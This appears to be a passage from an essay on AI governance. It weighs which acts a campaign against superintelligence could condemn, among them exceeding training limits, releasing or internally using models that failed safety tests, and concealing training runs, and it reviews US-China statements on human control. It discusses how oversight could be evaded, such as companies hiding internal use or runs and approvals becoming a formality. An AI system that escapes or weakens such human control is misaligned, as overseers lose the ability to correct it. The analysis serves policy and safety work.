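The word "superintelligence" is also losing its meaning. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the White House, the American and Chinese leaders agreed in September 2026 to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". If officials use the term for all AI, a word that campaigners hope to disgrace will also cover products that hardly anyone objects to, such as translation apps. Eugenicists, by contrast, dropped a word that was already disgraced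 and kept some of the practice.

### Using a model that failed its safety tests

Releasing a model after it has failed an agreed test would be a fairly clear offence. The test result is dated, the company knows about it, and a rule against such releases wouldn't affect safe models. Similarly, people who have no objection to cars condemn selling one that has failed its brake test.

So far the developers largely write their own tests. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) explains that some companies specify in advance which dangerous capabilities would require action. To test for one such capability, testers may ask novices to work through a simulation of the main steps in a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and compare their success. The difference is a matter of degree, so somebody still has to decide how large it must be for the model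 to fail the test.

The tests may also stop being informative. Companies often argue that a model is safe because it can't do certain dangerous tasks, which works only as long as there are tests it can't pass. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that such tests are becoming scarce. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, argued that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role policymakers expected of them. A superintelligent system would make this problem much worse, because people would have to devise tests for abilities that no human has.

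The public can see a release but not what a company does with a model internally. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026, the last of which scored well above the company's best public model. Nothing in the account suggests that any of them failed a test. But outsiders learned about all three from a chart the company chose to publish in December, and a company that broke the rule internally could choose not to publish one.

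### How the candidates compare

| Act | Clarity | Observability | Attribution | Evidence of intent | Cost to ordinary AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run above a limit | High, with counting rules | Low without inspectors | Easy for large companies, harder with rented or smuggled chips | Weak | Low at 10²⁶, higher as the limit falls |
| Data centre above a given size | High | High | Easy | Weak | High for a ban, lower for monitoring |
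| Handing AI research to AI | Low | Low | Easy once known | Fairly strong | Low to moderate |
| Declaring superintelligence as a goal | Moderate, as the word is changing | High | Easy | Strong, though it may be a boast | Almost none |
| Releasing a model that failed agreed tests | Fairly high, if the tests exist | High for the release, low for the result | Easy | Shows recklessness more than ambition | Low |
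| Using such a model internally | Fairly high, if the tests exist | Low | Easy once known | Shows recklessness more than ambition | Low |

Building a data centre and making an announcement are the easiest acts to see, but they are poor signs of danger. Handing research to AI is a much better sign, but outsiders can barely detect it. The British abolitionists had an easier choice, because a slave voyage was both easy to recognize and harmful in itself.

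Concealing a training run may be a better target for condemnation than exceeding any particular size. Under the draft treaty, a developer that starts a run above 10²² operations without reporting it has broken the rules, whatever the model turns out to do. Hiding a run from inspectors after promising to report it is hard to defend, even if people disagree about whether 10²⁴ is a sensible limit. Inspectors might not discover the run for months, but once they did, they would have a date, a culprit and reasonable grounds for suspecting the motive. This would work only after governments had created a duty to report, so a campaign can't begin with it.

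### A duty to keep people in control

Governments could require developers to keep humans in control instead of forbidding an act, as Rosert and Sauer propose for weapons. Developers would then have to prove they had done so, regardless of the model's size or what they called it.

The United States and China have both endorsed something like this, at least in words. President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but had not gone into a specific definition. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* reports that Xi called for keeping the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global regulation.

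The American account of the agreement is narrower. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described the agreement in a television interview the next day. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him more fully. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that it should not be autonomous "for major military actions". These are different rules, because an army makes many decisions that aren't major actions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

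Bessent's version would also do nothing to stop a bid for superintelligence, because a company could let AI run its entire research programme without any military decision. Xi's wording is broad enough to cover research, but a government could claim to respect it while doing almost anything. The two accounts overlap on a principle that already has wide public support, so campaigners can quote them when either government falls short of it.

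People would need to know what control requires in a laboratory before they could condemn a violation. A rule could require that a named person approve each new training run before it starts and be able to stop it. Outsiders could then ask for that person's name and the record of approval. The approval might still be a formality if AI designed hundreds of experiments a day.

A waiting period would be easier to check. Governments could require, for example, three months between the end of a model's training and its first use in the company's own research, so that people had time to examine it. Dean and Larsen consider how auditors could verify such delays from records of each chip's activity. The length of the delay would be arbitrary, like a speed limit, but a company that started using its new model in the second week would have broken the rule on a specific date.
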